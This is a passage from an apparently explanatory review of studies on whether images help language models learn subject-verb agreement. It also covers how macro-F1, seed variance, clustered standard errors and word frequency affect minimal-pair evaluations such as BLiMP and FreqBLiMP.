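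The decoder from GPT-2 scored above 95 on natural captions from the first measurement onward, and pictures changed its score by no more than 0.2 points. This is unsurprising because GPT-2's training text already contained many disambiguating sentences, but it shows that text alone is enough to learn the rule.

### Why did only the artificial pictures help?

Kuribayashi and Baldwin attribute the contrast to how easily a model can match words to parts of a picture. In the artificial data, every word has one visual counterpart and the picture contains nothing else. Natural captions match their pictures less closely. For example, "The walls over the toilet need a small cabinet" accompanies a picture with no cabinet. "Boys with eyes like that drive me crazy" accompanies a picture of one boy, so a model that counted the boys would predict a singular verb.

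Vision may not help with learning grammar, or it may help only learners who have something these models lack, such as prior knowledge or a parent who looks and points at the right object. Kuribayashi and Baldwin lean towards the second explanation because, with artificial data, the models can use a picture if the match is clear.

However, the artificial captions also differ from the natural ones in other ways. They have a tiny vocabulary and a single sentence pattern, and the action symbol on the subject's shape shows directly which object is acting. The experiment didn't vary these properties one at a time, so a clear match between words and pictures is a plausible but unproven explanation.

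Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, measured how well language and images match in several datasets. They used an existing model to score the similarity of each text to its own image and to a random image, then calculated how far apart the two sets of scores were, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely separate). The result was 0.92 for a collection based on ordinary image captions, 0.19 for instructional videos, and 0.01 for videos from cameras on children's heads. Models trained on the children's videos did little better than chance at matching words and sentences to pictures, while models trained on the captions did far better.

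This supports the view that current models need closely matched input. But it also makes the result on natural captions more puzzling, since captions are near the top of this scale and still gave no lasting help with agreement. One possible reason is that a caption can fit its picture well as a whole even if the picture doesn't show which noun the verb belongs to. (The two studies also used different caption collections.)

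The experiment's main limit is that it tested only one grammatical rule, subject-verb agreement. Kuribayashi and Baldwin chose this rule because suitable pictures are easy to find and because grammatical number usually corresponds to a visible number of objects. Rules for forming questions or passive sentences have little or no such visible counterpart. Pictures should therefore be unusually likely to help with agreement, which makes the weak result on natural captions more informative than it would be for most other rules. For the same reason, the large gain on artificial captions may not extend to the rest of grammar.

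The comparison has other limits. The natural training set had only about 3.5 million tokens, and all the models were captioning models that used still images. With two seeds per model, differences of a point or two could easily be noise.

### Do later studies agree?

Later studies mostly agree that pictures with natural captions do little to improve a model's grammar. They usually measure this with BLiMP, which has no pictures, so they test whether training with pictures helps a model on plain text. Kuribayashi and Baldwin also ran this test on three models, one trained with the correct pictures, one with white noise and one with pictures that belonged to other captions. All three scored about 59%.

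In *Acquiring Linguistic Knowledge from Multimodal Input*, Amariucai and Warstadt (2024) separately varied the amount of text (10 million or 100 million words) and the number of images (none to 4 million). On BLiMP, more images improved results for the agreement of words like "herself", slightly worsened them for agreement between determiners and nouns, and barely changed them for subject-verb agreement.

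Much of the other evidence comes from BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on at most 100 million words, roughly the scale of a child's experience. In 2024 and 2025 it had a separate track for models that learn from text and images. No entry in 2024 beat the organizers' baseline models. The track had only one entry in 2025, which also scored below the baselines (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). The organizers then dropped the track, though teams may still use images in the main competition (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4*).

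Two other groups beat the baselines on BLiMP. The stronger of the two 2025 baselines scored 72.2%. Ganescu, Salhan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking to Learn*, reached about 75% with a model that adjusts for each word how much it uses the picture, although a version without this mechanism scored just as high. They suspect that the competition's image data limit what models can learn, because each picture is supplied as a single list of numbers with little information about where things are in it.

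Showing that pictures help requires comparing a multimodal model with a similar model trained without them, not just with a multimodal baseline. Takmaz, Bylinina and Dotlačil (2025) made this comparison in *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models*. Their best text-only model scored 74.8% on BLiMP and their best multimodal model 73.8%, even though the multimodal model was trained on the same ordinary text plus 50 million words of captions.

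It would be easy to conclude from results like these that pictures harm grammar. Hotta, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Before You Leap*, show why this doesn't follow. Under the BabyLM limit, captions count towards the 100 million words, so a model that learns from pictures reads less ordinary text. In their setup, captions replaced half of the text, and the half that remained had a different composition. The share of conversations with children rose from 28% to 57%, and there was no longer any text from Wikipedia or film subtitles. Hotta and colleagues therefore trained a third model on the same captions without the pictures. These are the average BLiMP scores over three training runs, for a model that runs its layers four times in a row:

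| Training data | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100 million words of ordinary text | 76.2% |
| 50 million words of text and 50 million of captions, with pictures | 72.3% |
| The same text and captions, without pictures | 70.5% |

The drop from the first row to the third comes from the changed language and the different way of grouping it into training batches, since neither model had pictures. Adding the pictures raised the score by 1.85 points on average. The gain was positive in all three runs, but the 95% confidence interval goes from −1.7 to 5.4, so the true effect could be zero. Wrong pictures made the models much worse at predicting captions, which shows that they did use the pictures. Hotta and colleagues also tried more detailed image data, with one run per setting, and found no clear benefit for BLiMP.

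The comparison by Takmaz and colleagues has the same weakness, because only their multimodal model was trained on captions. Kuribayashi and Baldwin avoided the problem by training each model and its control on identical captions.

Bylinina (2026), in *Augustinian BabyLM*, found another way to avoid replacing other text with captions. Language models normally start with random numbers for each word in their vocabulary. Bylinina replaced these with averaged image features for the words that had pictures, then trained the models on text only. In nine configurations, the pictures had no consistent effect on BLiMP, but all nine models got better at judging which properties an object has. On pairs like "A cucumber is green" and "A dune is green", where both sentences are grammatical but only one is plausible, scores rose by 2 to 3 points in each of three runs. The image features seem to help these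 models learn more about what words refer to than about how sentences are built.

*(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (Studdiford and Misra, 2026) reports a more positive result on a different question, whether a model that already follows the agreement rule can apply it to a noun whose number was shown only in pictures. Studdiford and Misra added two invented words to two versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that takes text and images as input. One word was paired with pictures of a single imaginary creature and the other with pictures of several. The captions, such as "Look at the" plus the new word, were otherwise identical, and each word was a single token with no visible "-s", so only the pictures showed which word was plural. Training changed only the numbers that represent the two new words.

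Studdiford and Misra then tested the new words as subjects in 2,800 minimal pairs, with up to three attractors between the subject and the verb. Over 50 training runs, both models chose the right verb form more often than chance, even with three attractors. Their accuracy was lower than with real nouns and fell as the number of attractors rose. In the smaller model, the representation of each new word had moved towards those of real singular or plural nouns, and it moved further when the model learned from pictures than from sentences whose verbs showed the word's number.

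This doesn't conflict with the weak results on natural captions. Qwen3-VL had already learned agreement from huge amounts of text, so the pictures only had to supply the number of one noun. The pictures were also about as clear as Kuribayashi and Baldwin's artificial ones, since each showed either one creature or several and its caption was about nothing else.

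## How do many comparisons become one score, and what can macro-F1 hide?

Accuracy is the usual summary of results on a set of minimal pairs, but Kuribayashi and Baldwin reported macro-F1 for their captioning models. The two measures can differ a lot for the same choices. A model that always picks the same verb form can have high accuracy and low macro-F1, and a model can score below 50 on macro-F1 even when its accuracy is above 50%.

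### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a test set has 100 captions, of which 80 need a plural verb and 20 need a singular one. For each caption, the verb form in the more probable sentence counts as the model's choice. To get macro-F1, we first treat each verb form as a class and calculate three numbers for it:

precision = right choices of the form / all choices of the form

recall = right choices of the form / all captions that need the form

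F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are high. It equals twice the number of correct choices of the form, divided by the sum of the number of times the form is chosen and the number of captions that need it. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the classes' F1 scores.

One model always chooses the plural, while another gets 64 of the 80 plural captions and 16 of the 20 singular ones right.

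| | Always plural | 64 plural and 16 singular right |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Plural: precision, recall, F1 | 0.80, 1.00, 0.89 | 0.94, 0.80, 0.86 |
| Singular: precision, recall, F1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.80, 0.62 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.74 |

The first model never chooses the singular, so its singular precision is 0/0, which counts as 0 by convention. Both models are 80% accurate, although the first could reach that score without using the captions. Macro-F1 separates them because the F1 score for the 20 singular captions counts for half of the average.

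The second model is equally good at both verb forms, but its macro-F1 is still below 0.80. It chooses the singular for 16 plural captions, which halves the precision of the small singular class. With 50 captions of each kind and the same recall, its macro-F1 would be 0.80. As Opitz (2024) notes in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, macro-F1 therefore doesn't strictly treat all classes equally. Macro recall, the average of the recalls for each class, does treat them equally. It is 0.5 for the first model and 0.8 for the second, whatever the mix of captions.

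### Which classes, and which formula?

These results depend on using the verb forms as classes. We could instead use "grammatical" and "ungrammatical" as the classes and count each sentence of a pair separately. The more probable sentence then gets the label "grammatical" and its partner the label "ungrammatical". If the model gets k of N pairs right, each class contains N sentences and is assigned N labels, k of them correct. Both F1 scores are 2k / (N + N), or k/N, so macro-F1 equals accuracy. Both models in the table would score 0.80, and macro-F1 would no longer distinguish the one that always chooses the plural from the other.

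The name "macro-F1" is also used for two different formulas, as Opitz and Burst (2019) found in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*. One averages the F1 scores of the classes, as above. The other averages precision and recall over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. The second score is never lower than the first and can be almost 0.5 higher. In one of their examples, a classifier gets all 100 items of one class right but only 100 of the 10,100 items of the other. It is wrong 98% of the time, and its macro-F1 is 0.02 by the first formula and 0.50 by the second. Opitz and Burst recommend the first.

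Papers often don't say which formula they used to calculate a score. Opitz checked 42 overview papers from SemEval, a yearly event where teams compete on language-processing tasks, and found that fewer than a quarter gave a formula for their measure. The most common measure was macro-F1, which has two formulas. One team learned only after developing its system that the organizers had used the other formula.

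### What a model scores without the rule

A macro-F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing what simple strategies would score. The table compares the earlier 80/20 test set to one with equal numbers of singular and plural captions. All the captions are disambiguating, so the linear rule always gives the wrong verb.

| Strategy | Accuracy, 50/50 | Macro-F1, 50/50 | Accuracy, 80/20 | Macro-F1, 80/20 |
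|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always plural | 50% | 0.33 | 80% | 0.44 |
| Always singular | 50% | 0.33 | 20% | 0.17 |
| Coin flip | 50% | 0.50 | 50% | 0.45 |
| Linear rule | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Hierarchical rule | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 |

The chance level of 50 for macro-F1 (on a 0–100 scale) is the score of a coin flip on a balanced test set. A coin flip's score falls as the classes become less equal, to about 37 with a 95/5 split. Opitz and Burst simulated random guessing on 1,000 data sets with that split, and the highest macro-F1 was about 41.

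On a balanced set, the cost of one-sided answers has a simple form. Let a be the accuracy and d the difference between the recalls of the two verb forms. Then

macro-F1 = (4a − d²) / (4 − d²)

If the model is equally good at both forms, d is 0 and macro-F1 equals accuracy. If it always chooses one form, a is 0.5 and d is 1, so macro-F1 is 1/3. A model that gets every plural caption right and a tenth of the singular ones falls between these cases. Its accuracy is 55%, slightly above chance, but its macro-F1 is only 0.44.

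On a balanced set, a macro-F1 between 0.33 and 0.50 may mean that the model chooses the wrong verb more often than the right one, or that it chooses one form nearly all the time. Only a score below that range guarantees that most choices are wrong.

### The scores near 33 in the captioning experiment

This ambiguity affects the captioning experiment, because Kuribayashi and Baldwin interpret scores below 50 as a preference for the linear rule. Subtracting a model's gain from its score gives the score of its white-noise control. For ViT-base at step 100 on artificial captions, this is 90.6 − 57.4 = 33.2. Seven of the controls scored between 33.2 and 35.6 at this step, close to the 33.3 a model would get by always choosing the same verb form on a balanced test set.

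If the program drew the number combinations equally often, about half of the test captions should need a singular verb and half a plural one. The artificial captions use the number words "a", "two" and "three", which gives nine combinations for the subject and the other noun. Four of these are disambiguating because one noun is singular and the other plural, and the subject is singular in two of the four. The other five are ambiguous and make up nearly all the training captions. Only one of the five has a singular subject, so about four in five training captions have a plural verb. Early in training, a model could therefore plausibly choose the plural every time.

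A model that followed the linear rule on two thirds of the captions and the hierarchical rule on the other third, in the same proportions for singular and plural subjects, would also score 33.3. But it is not obvious why seven controls would reach nearly the same mixture after 100 steps, whereas a model that always chose one form would get this score.

This inference from published averages could be wrong. The two training runs behind each score may have differed. The inference also requires the classes to be the two verb forms. If they were "grammatical" and "ungrammatical", macro-F1 would equal accuracy, and always choosing the same verb form would score 50. The paper doesn't link to its code, which could settle the question. Always choosing the same form gets the same score under both macro-F1 formulas, so it doesn't matter here which one was used. The recall of each verb form would decide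 between the explanations. Always choosing the plural would give 100% recall for plural verbs and 0% for singular ones, while the mixture of rules would give about 33% for both.

If the controls did always choose one form, pictures still helped a great deal at step 100. The ViT-base model with pictures was about 91% accurate and its control would have been 50% accurate, a gain of about 41 points, compared with 57 points in macro-F1. But the pictures would have helped the model stop always choosing one verb form, rather than stop following the linear rule. Two of the models with pictures, ViT-huge and BEiT-large, may also have always chosen one form, since they too scored below 50 at this step. This can't explain every score below 50 in the study, because always choosing one form on a balanced set can't produce a score well below 33.

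### Margins and constructions

Accuracy and macro-F1 don't depend on the size of the margins, so a model can improve steadily for some time before any of its choices change. The average margin shows this progress, but a few extreme pairs can dominate it. If four pairs had margins of +0.1, +0.1, +0.1 and −3, accuracy would be 75% but the average margin would be about −0.7. Reporting both accuracy and the average margin is more informative than reporting either alone.

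A single score can also combine constructions that a model handles very differently. Gallagher and Heyer (2026), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment*, tested seven models on the endings that Georgian nouns take as subjects and objects. The right ending depends on the noun's role and on the form of the verb. In each of 370 tests, the model had to give the correct form of a noun a higher probability than two incorrect ones, so random choice would be correct 33% of the time. The three forms are the nominative, the dative and the ergative (which marks the subject of a past-tense verb that has an object).

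These results come from one model, a multilingual version of Google's BERT. BERT fills in a missing word using the text on both sides of it.

| Correct form | Role of the noun | Tests | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominative | Subject without an object | 70 | 100% |
| Nominative | Subject, present or future | 50 | 92% |
| Nominative | Object, past | 50 | 98% |
| Nominative | Object, perfective | 50 | 98% |
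| Dative | Object, present or future | 50 | 42% |
| Dative | Subject, perfective | 50 | 36% |
| Ergative | Subject, past | 50 | 8% |

Pooled accuracy across all 370 tests is 69%, about twice the chance level. But the nominative is the right answer in 220 of them, so a model that always chose it would score 59%. Recall is 97% for the nominative, 39% for the dative and 8% for the ergative, an average of 48%. The pooled accuracy overstates how well the model handles Georgian case marking, because the model mainly chooses the nominative.

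BLiMP reduces this problem by using the same number of pairs for each of its 67 contrasts, but its overall score can still hide complete failure on a few of them. For tests with few classes, Opitz recommends reporting each class's recall and more than one summary measure.

### Training the same model again

Two models with the same design and training data can differ because of the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does Syntax Need to Grow on Trees?*, trained neural networks on sentences that, much like the ambiguous captions, fitted both a linear and a hierarchical rule. For one type of network, accuracy on sentences that distinguish the rules ranged from 17% to 90% across seeds.

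The average over seeds may not describe any of the runs. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small language models to turn statements into questions, with 50 seeds for each mixture of training data. The hierarchical rule turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?". The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb instead, giving "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?". All the questions in the training data fitted both rules. Qin and colleagues varied the other sentences, which the model only had to copy, to favour one rule or the other.

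Every run was perfect on new questions that fitted both rules. On questions that distinguished the rules, stable runs ended at either 100% or 0% accuracy, while the others kept swinging between high and low accuracy. With some mixtures, some stable runs ended at 100% and others at 0%. An average near 50% could therefore come from some models that had fully learned the hierarchical rule and others that had fully learned the linear one.

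The captioning experiment used two seeds, which are too few to detect such a split reliably. If half of runs ended at 100% and half at 0%, two runs would agree half the time, and the result would look stable. This matters less on natural captions, because most encoders ended with similar scores of around 82. At step 100 on artificial captions, the pretrained encoders' scores ranged from about 38 to 91, and more seeds would help show how much of this variation came from the encoders.

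Two runs with similar scores can also get different items right. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs for each of five language model sizes, mostly on multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, and only two of the 50 runs were clear outliers. But agreement between runs on individual answers was only about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical answers. A single run is therefore weak evidence about which pairs a given model design tends to get wrong, even if its total score is reliable.

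### How many independent observations?

Even for one trained model, the score depends on which test items the researchers happened to use. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random sample from a much larger population of possible items. If they are independent, the standard error of an accuracy a measured on n items is

SE = √(a(1 − a) / n)

and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction. For an accuracy of 80% on 1,000 pairs, that is 2.5 points either way. The natural test set of Kuribayashi and Baldwin has 1,253 captions, so a score of about 82 is uncertain by roughly 2 points (treating macro-F1 as if it were accuracy). Most of the differences between models with and without pictures at the end of training were smaller than this.

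Pairs from the same template are usually not independent. If a model has trouble with one verb, it will probably fail on many captions with that verb. The 5,000 artificial test captions use only ten actions, so if success depended entirely on the verb, they would amount to ten independent observations. The standard error at 80% accuracy would then be about 13 percentage points instead of 0.6.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors for items that come in related groups. To the square of the ordinary standard error, this method adds a term for how far the results within each group rise and fall together:

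SE² (clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ is 1 if the model gets item i right and 0 otherwise, s̄ is the average, and the sum is over all ordered pairs of different items from the same group. The extra term is about zero if the results within groups are unrelated, and each group counts as a single observation if they are identical. Miller calculated the ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three existing tests. The clustered error was three times as large as the ordinary one on DROP, which has many questions about each passage, and almost twice as large on MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages.

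The difference could be larger for BLiMP because its groups are so big, with 1,000 pairs per contrast. GPT-2's original accuracy of 81.5% on 67,000 pairs has an ordinary margin of error of 0.3 points. If the results for two pairs of the same contrast have a correlation of just 0.1, the margin of error becomes about ten times as large, or 3 points.

Whether this correction is appropriate depends on the claim. If the claim is only about BLiMP's 67 contrasts, they are the whole population, and more pairs of each kind make the result more precise. For a claim about English grammar in general, the contrasts are a sample, and generating more pairs from the same templates helps little. Warstadt and colleagues didn't choose the contrasts at random, so even a clustered interval is only a rough guide to how a model would do on the rest of the grammar.

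Comparisons between models can be more precise than the separate scores suggest. Two models tested on the same items tend to get the same ones wrong, and Miller recommends calculating the standard error from the item-by-item differences. Suppose two models score 80% and 82% on the same 1,000 independent pairs, and their results have a correlation of 0.7. The 2-point difference has a margin of error of 3.4 points if we ignore the pairing, but 1.9 points if we use it, so the interval around the difference just excludes zero. This method would suit the captioning models and their white-noise controls, which were scored on the same tests.

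Macro-F1 isn't an average of item scores, so these formulas don't apply to it directly. A common alternative is the bootstrap, in which a program repeatedly draws new test sets from the existing items, with replacement, and recalculates the score each time. If the items come from templates, it should draw whole groups instead of single items. The Python library *evalci* (2026) can do such calculations for both grouped items and paired models. An interval based on the items describes only how the same trained model might do on other items. Finding out how another seed would do requires further training runs.

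## Does it matter how common the words are?

Word frequency matters mainly when the two sentences contain different words. A rare word that is in both sentences lowers both probabilities by about the same factor, so its effect largely cancels when we subtract the log probabilities. But if the sentences differ in a word and one of the two words is more common, the difference in frequency still affects the margin. It can make a model fail a pair even though the model has learned something about the rule.

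### Weighing frequency against context

The caption "two red rectangles with a black circle play soccer" can be compared with an ungrammatical version that has "plays" instead of "play". Replacing "rectangles" with the rarer "rhombuses" would make both captions less probable, but the probability of the words before the verb would still cancel exactly in the comparison. The probability of a rare word after the verb cancels only approximately, because the model may assign it a slightly higher probability after one verb form than after the other. A rare subject can also affect the comparison indirectly if the model hasn't learned that it is plural.

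The verbs themselves don't cancel. Bayes' theorem splits their log-ratio into two parts:

log [P(v⁺ | c) / P(v⁻ | c)] = log [P(v⁺) / P(v⁻)] + log [P(c | v⁺) / P(c | v⁻)]

The left side is the log-odds of the correct verb form v⁺ against the incorrect form v⁻ in the context c. The first term on the right compares their unigram probabilities, or how often each form occurs regardless of context. The second term is the evidence from the context, which is how much more likely the context is with the correct form than with the incorrect one. For a captioning model, the context includes the picture.

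Suppose that "plays" is three times as common as "play", and that the subject is plural, so "play" is correct. The log-odds of "play" over "plays" start at −ln 3, or −1.10. If the context is twice as likely with "play" as with "plays", it adds ln 2, or 0.69. The total is −0.41, so the model gives "plays" 1.5 times the probability of "play" and fails the pair, even though the context shifted the odds toward "play".

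For a singular subject, the same frequency difference helps. The table shows the log-odds for two strengths of evidence in favour of the right form:

| Evidence for the right form | Plural subject | Singular subject | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | −0.41 | +1.79 | +0.69 |
| 10 to 1 | +1.20 | +3.40 | +2.30 |

With the weaker evidence, the model always chooses "plays". With the stronger evidence, it gets everything right, and the frequency difference affects only the size of the margins. Averaging the log-odds over a singular and a plural version of the same sentence removes the frequency term completely, since it is added once and subtracted once. (Some scoring formulas try to subtract it directly.)

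Real differences in frequency are often larger than three to one. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, give counts from the Pile, a large collection of training text. "Is" occurs about 2.5 times as often as "are", "know" 12 times as often as "knows", and "avoid" 22 times as often as "avoids". These counts exaggerate the problem somewhat because "avoid" is also the infinitive and the form used with "I" and "you". A model that has learned where infinitives occur can use context to discount those uses.

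Frequency matters most when a model has learned little from context, such as early in training. Michaelov and Arnett tested the 50 PolyPythia training runs at many points. At first, the models nearly always gave "is" a higher probability than "are", whatever the subject. With other verbs, they preferred the plural form, which is more common. Somewhere between steps 128 and 512, their preferences began to depend on the noun just before the verb, so attractors caused errors. Later, their accuracy improved on all types of sentence.

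This pattern makes it more plausible that, at step 100, Kuribayashi and Baldwin's white-noise controls always chose the plural, the more common form in their training captions. But the PolyPythia models were trained on far more varied text, so the step numbers are not directly comparable.

### Common nouns and common verbs

Two earlier studies seem to disagree about whether frequency matters. *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models* (Yu, Sie and colleagues, 2020) tested between 704 and 916 nouns in each of three models, GPT-2, Transformer-XL and BERT. It used ten types of minimal pair, covering subject-verb agreement and words like "himself", with 500 sentences generated for each noun and type. Some nouns had consistently larger margins than others, across types of pair and often across models. But a noun's frequency explained at most 0.1% of the variation,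 even though the most common nouns were more than 10,000 times as frequent as the rarest.

In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) found a large effect for verbs. They trained BERT on Wikipedia and tested it on grammatical but meaningless sentences. BERT made errors in 2.2% of cases when the right verb form was at least 16 times as common as the wrong one, and in 62.5% when the wrong form was at least 16 times as common as the right one. An extreme example is "combat", which is also a noun and occurred 102 times as often as "combats".

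A verb form that is more common than its competitor also tends to be common overall, so this comparison doesn't show whether errors depend on the form's relative frequency or its absolute frequency. To separate the two, Wei and colleagues removed every sentence containing any of 60 chosen verbs from the training text, put back controlled numbers of them, and trained new models. When the singular and plural forms were equally common, errors fell steadily as the number of examples of each rose from 1 to 10,000. When the count of one form stayed fixed and its competitor became more common, errors on the fixed form rose. Both kinds of frequency therefore affect errors.

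Wei and colleagues then used probes to test whether a verb form's number, singular or plural, could be read from BERT's internal states. For very rare forms it often couldn't, and BERT seemed to need between 10 and 100 examples to learn a form's number. When a form had a much more common competitor, its number was no harder to read, but BERT still tended to choose the competitor. A wrong choice in such a pair therefore doesn't show that the model lacks this information. Frequency may have outweighed the rule, or the model may have had no rule to apply, and Wei and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

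The two studies are compatible, for three reasons:

- **The noun is shared and the verb is not.** In "The zombie walks" and "The zombie walk", the frequency of "zombie" cancels, while the difference in frequency between "walks" and "walk" remains.
- **The scores in the noun study cancel the verbs' frequency.** Yu and colleagues averaged the margins for singular and plural subjects, as in the last column of the table above. They also drew the verbs for every noun at random from the same list, so a general preference for one verb form couldn't make rare nouns look worse than common ones.
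- **Most of the nouns were probably common enough.** Yu and colleagues describe nouns with about 100 occurrences as doing no worse than nouns with a million. If nouns are about as easy to learn as verbs, 100 occurrences should be enough for a model to learn whether a noun is singular or plural.

Yu and colleagues studied only nouns and left verbs for future work, so the title of their paper is broader than its result.

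### BLiMP with rarer words

BLiMP uses mostly common words, so high scores on it might depend on familiar vocabulary. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) tests this by rebuilding all 67 of BLiMP's contrasts at three levels of word frequency, with 1,000 pairs per contrast at each level. It replaces nouns, verbs and adjectives but keeps names and function words such as "the". The levels use the Zipf scale, the base-10 logarithm of a word's occurrences per billion words, so one point is a tenfold difference in frequency.

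| Level | Zipf range | Occurrences per million words | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 3.5–5.5 | 3 to 300 | Andrea isn't avoided/responded by Irene. |
| Rare | 2.4–3.2 | 0.25 to 1.6 | All fitters are lauded/toiled by most laymen. |
| Very rare | 1.2–2.2 | 0.016 to 0.16 | These enterprisers were lugged/lolled by the gasman. |

In the examples, the first verb is grammatical and the second is not, because only a verb that takes an object can form this kind of passive. At the two rarer levels, both verbs in a passive pair always come from the same frequency range. The benchmark therefore mainly tests the effect of making all the words less familiar, rather than making one competing word much more common than the other.

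White and Arase tested seven base models by comparing the log-probabilities of whole sentences:

| Model | Accuracy, common | Accuracy, rare | Accuracy, very rare | Change in average margin, common to very rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 78.3% | 77.2% | 76.4% | −0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.6% | 77.5% | 76.0% | −0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.7% | 75.1% | 73.9% | −0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.9% | 75.3% | 74.5% | −0.08 |
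| Mistral 7B | 78.5% | 78.1% | 77.7% | +0.07 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.1% | 78.2% | 77.5% | +0.10 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 77.3% | 76.9% | 75.7% | −0.10 |

When White and Arase sorted the grammatical sentences by the frequency of their words, the log-probability per word (natural log) fell by an average of 2.58 from the most frequent group to the least frequent. This makes each word about 13 times less probable, and an eight-word sentence almost a billion times less probable. Yet accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points between the common and very rare levels, and the average margin hardly changed. This is strong evidence that the frequency of shared words largely cancels within a pair. The bigger Gemma and Qwen models lost more accuracy than the smaller ones, so larger models were not consistently more robust.

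Comparisons with the original BLiMP are less informative. Six of the seven models scored lower on the new common-word pairs than on the original ones, and the median difference was 1.6 points. So rebuilding the test set with other common words lowered accuracy about as much as making the words very rare did.

### Where the average misleads

The small overall change hides large changes in both directions. These figures are averages over six of the models, without the smaller Gemma model:

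| Contrast | Accuracy, common | Accuracy, very rare | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive with "by" | 79.9% | 65.8% | −14.1 |
| Passive without "by" | 81.3% | 71.7% | −9.6 |
| "Himself" or "herself" refers to the subject of its own clause | 65.3% | 55.4% | −9.9 |
| "Himself", "herself" or "itself" matches the subject's gender | 97.4% | 89.9% | −7.5 |
| Verb agrees with its subject across a relative clause | 65.5% | 74.6% | +9.1 |

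The contrasts that became harder depend on facts about particular words. To choose between "Splicers weren't readjusted" and "Splicers weren't flounced", a model must have learned that "readjust" takes an object and "flounce" normally doesn't. To choose between "Every opa isn't slicing himself" and the same sentence with "itself", it must have learned that an opa is a grandfather. A model could have learned the general rule perfectly and still fail these pairs because it hasn't learned the word.

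Agreement is different because the ending of a word often shows its number, even if the word is unfamiliar. This explains why rare words might not lower agreement scores, but not why the scores improved. White and Arase suggest that common words make the wrong verb seem natural. In "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has incorporated some takeovers", the wrong verb "have" would directly follow "sergeants", and "sergeants have" is a natural sequence. The version with very rare words is "This gamine who had homogenized most zombis has whopped some galangals", where "zombis have" is much less familiar.

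The effect of these attractors on accuracy supports this explanation. Compared with similar sentences without an attractor, the median loss of accuracy was 24.3 points with common words and 17.1 with very rare ones. All seven models did better on the sentences with attractors when the words were very rare, but they still failed about a quarter of them, so rare words removed only part of the difficulty.

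An older study shows that unfamiliar language doesn't generally help with attractors. *Does BERT really agree?* (Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau, 2022) tested BERT on agreement in meaningful sentences and in random combinations of words with the same structure, such as "The bombings that the tune picks flow". Without an attractor, BERT usually did nearly as well on the random sentences, but with one, its accuracy on them dropped close to chance. That study compared sensible sentences with nonsense, whereas the sentences in FreqBLiMP are often odd at every level, and the models also differ greatly in size. The gain in FreqBLiMP is best understood as the absence of a trap that its common-word sentences contain, not as evidence that models handle agreement better when the words make no sense together.

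The largest drop in the benchmark is in a contrast between adjectives that behave like "tough" and ones that don't, where average accuracy over all seven models fell from 46.8% to 22.4%. But there are few suitable adjectives, so the program often had to use ones outside the intended frequency range. At the very rare level, only 10.5% of the grammatical sentences and none of the ungrammatical ones had a critical adjective that was rare enough. This drop is therefore weak evidence about the effect of word frequency.

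### Are the rare sentences still good test items?

Accuracy might be lower on rare words only because the program produced bad pairs. To check this, White and Arase had three native speakers judge 720 pairs, 15 for each of 12 contrasts at each of the three levels and in the original BLiMP. They chose eight of the contrasts because the models had got worse on them, three because the models had stayed stable, and one as an exploratory case. For each pair, the speakers chose the sentence they thought was correct or said they couldn't decide.

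| Contrasts and level | Correct, when speakers decided | Couldn't decide |
|---|---|---|
| Models got worse, common | 97.7% | 15.6% |
| Models got worse, very rare | 87.7% | 32.5% |
| Models stable, common | 98.4% | 7.4% |
| Models stable, very rare | 98.4% | 5.2% |

People had trouble with the same group of contrasts as the models. When the words in that group were very rare, people chose the intended sentence only about 59% of the time, counting undecided answers as failures. More than half of those undecided answers cited unknown words, compared with 2% at the common level. Speakers rated the very rare sentences in the stable group as slightly less natural than those in the other group but still judged almost all of them correctly, so strangeness alone doesn't explain the difficulty.

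Bad or unclear pairs explain part of the models' decline, but probably not all of it. When White and Arase asked the models directly whether sentences were acceptable, accuracy on the eight contrasts fell by 6.7 points from common to very rare words. Accuracy fell by 4.2 points on the pairs where at least two of the three speakers had chosen the intended sentence. This filter removed more pairs at some frequency levels than at others, so the 4.2-point drop is only a rough estimate of the effect of frequency.

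White and Arase also tested whether the models depended on collocations, words that often occur together. They extracted grammatically linked pairs of content words from each sentence, such as a verb and its object, and looked them up in a large corpus of American English. The share of pairs that never occurred in the corpus rose from 17.7% in the common-word sentences to 86.3% in the sentences with very rare words, yet average accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. Among sentences with the same contrast and frequency level, accuracy rose from 75.8% for the quarter with the least familiar word pairs to 78.0% for the quarter with the most familiar.

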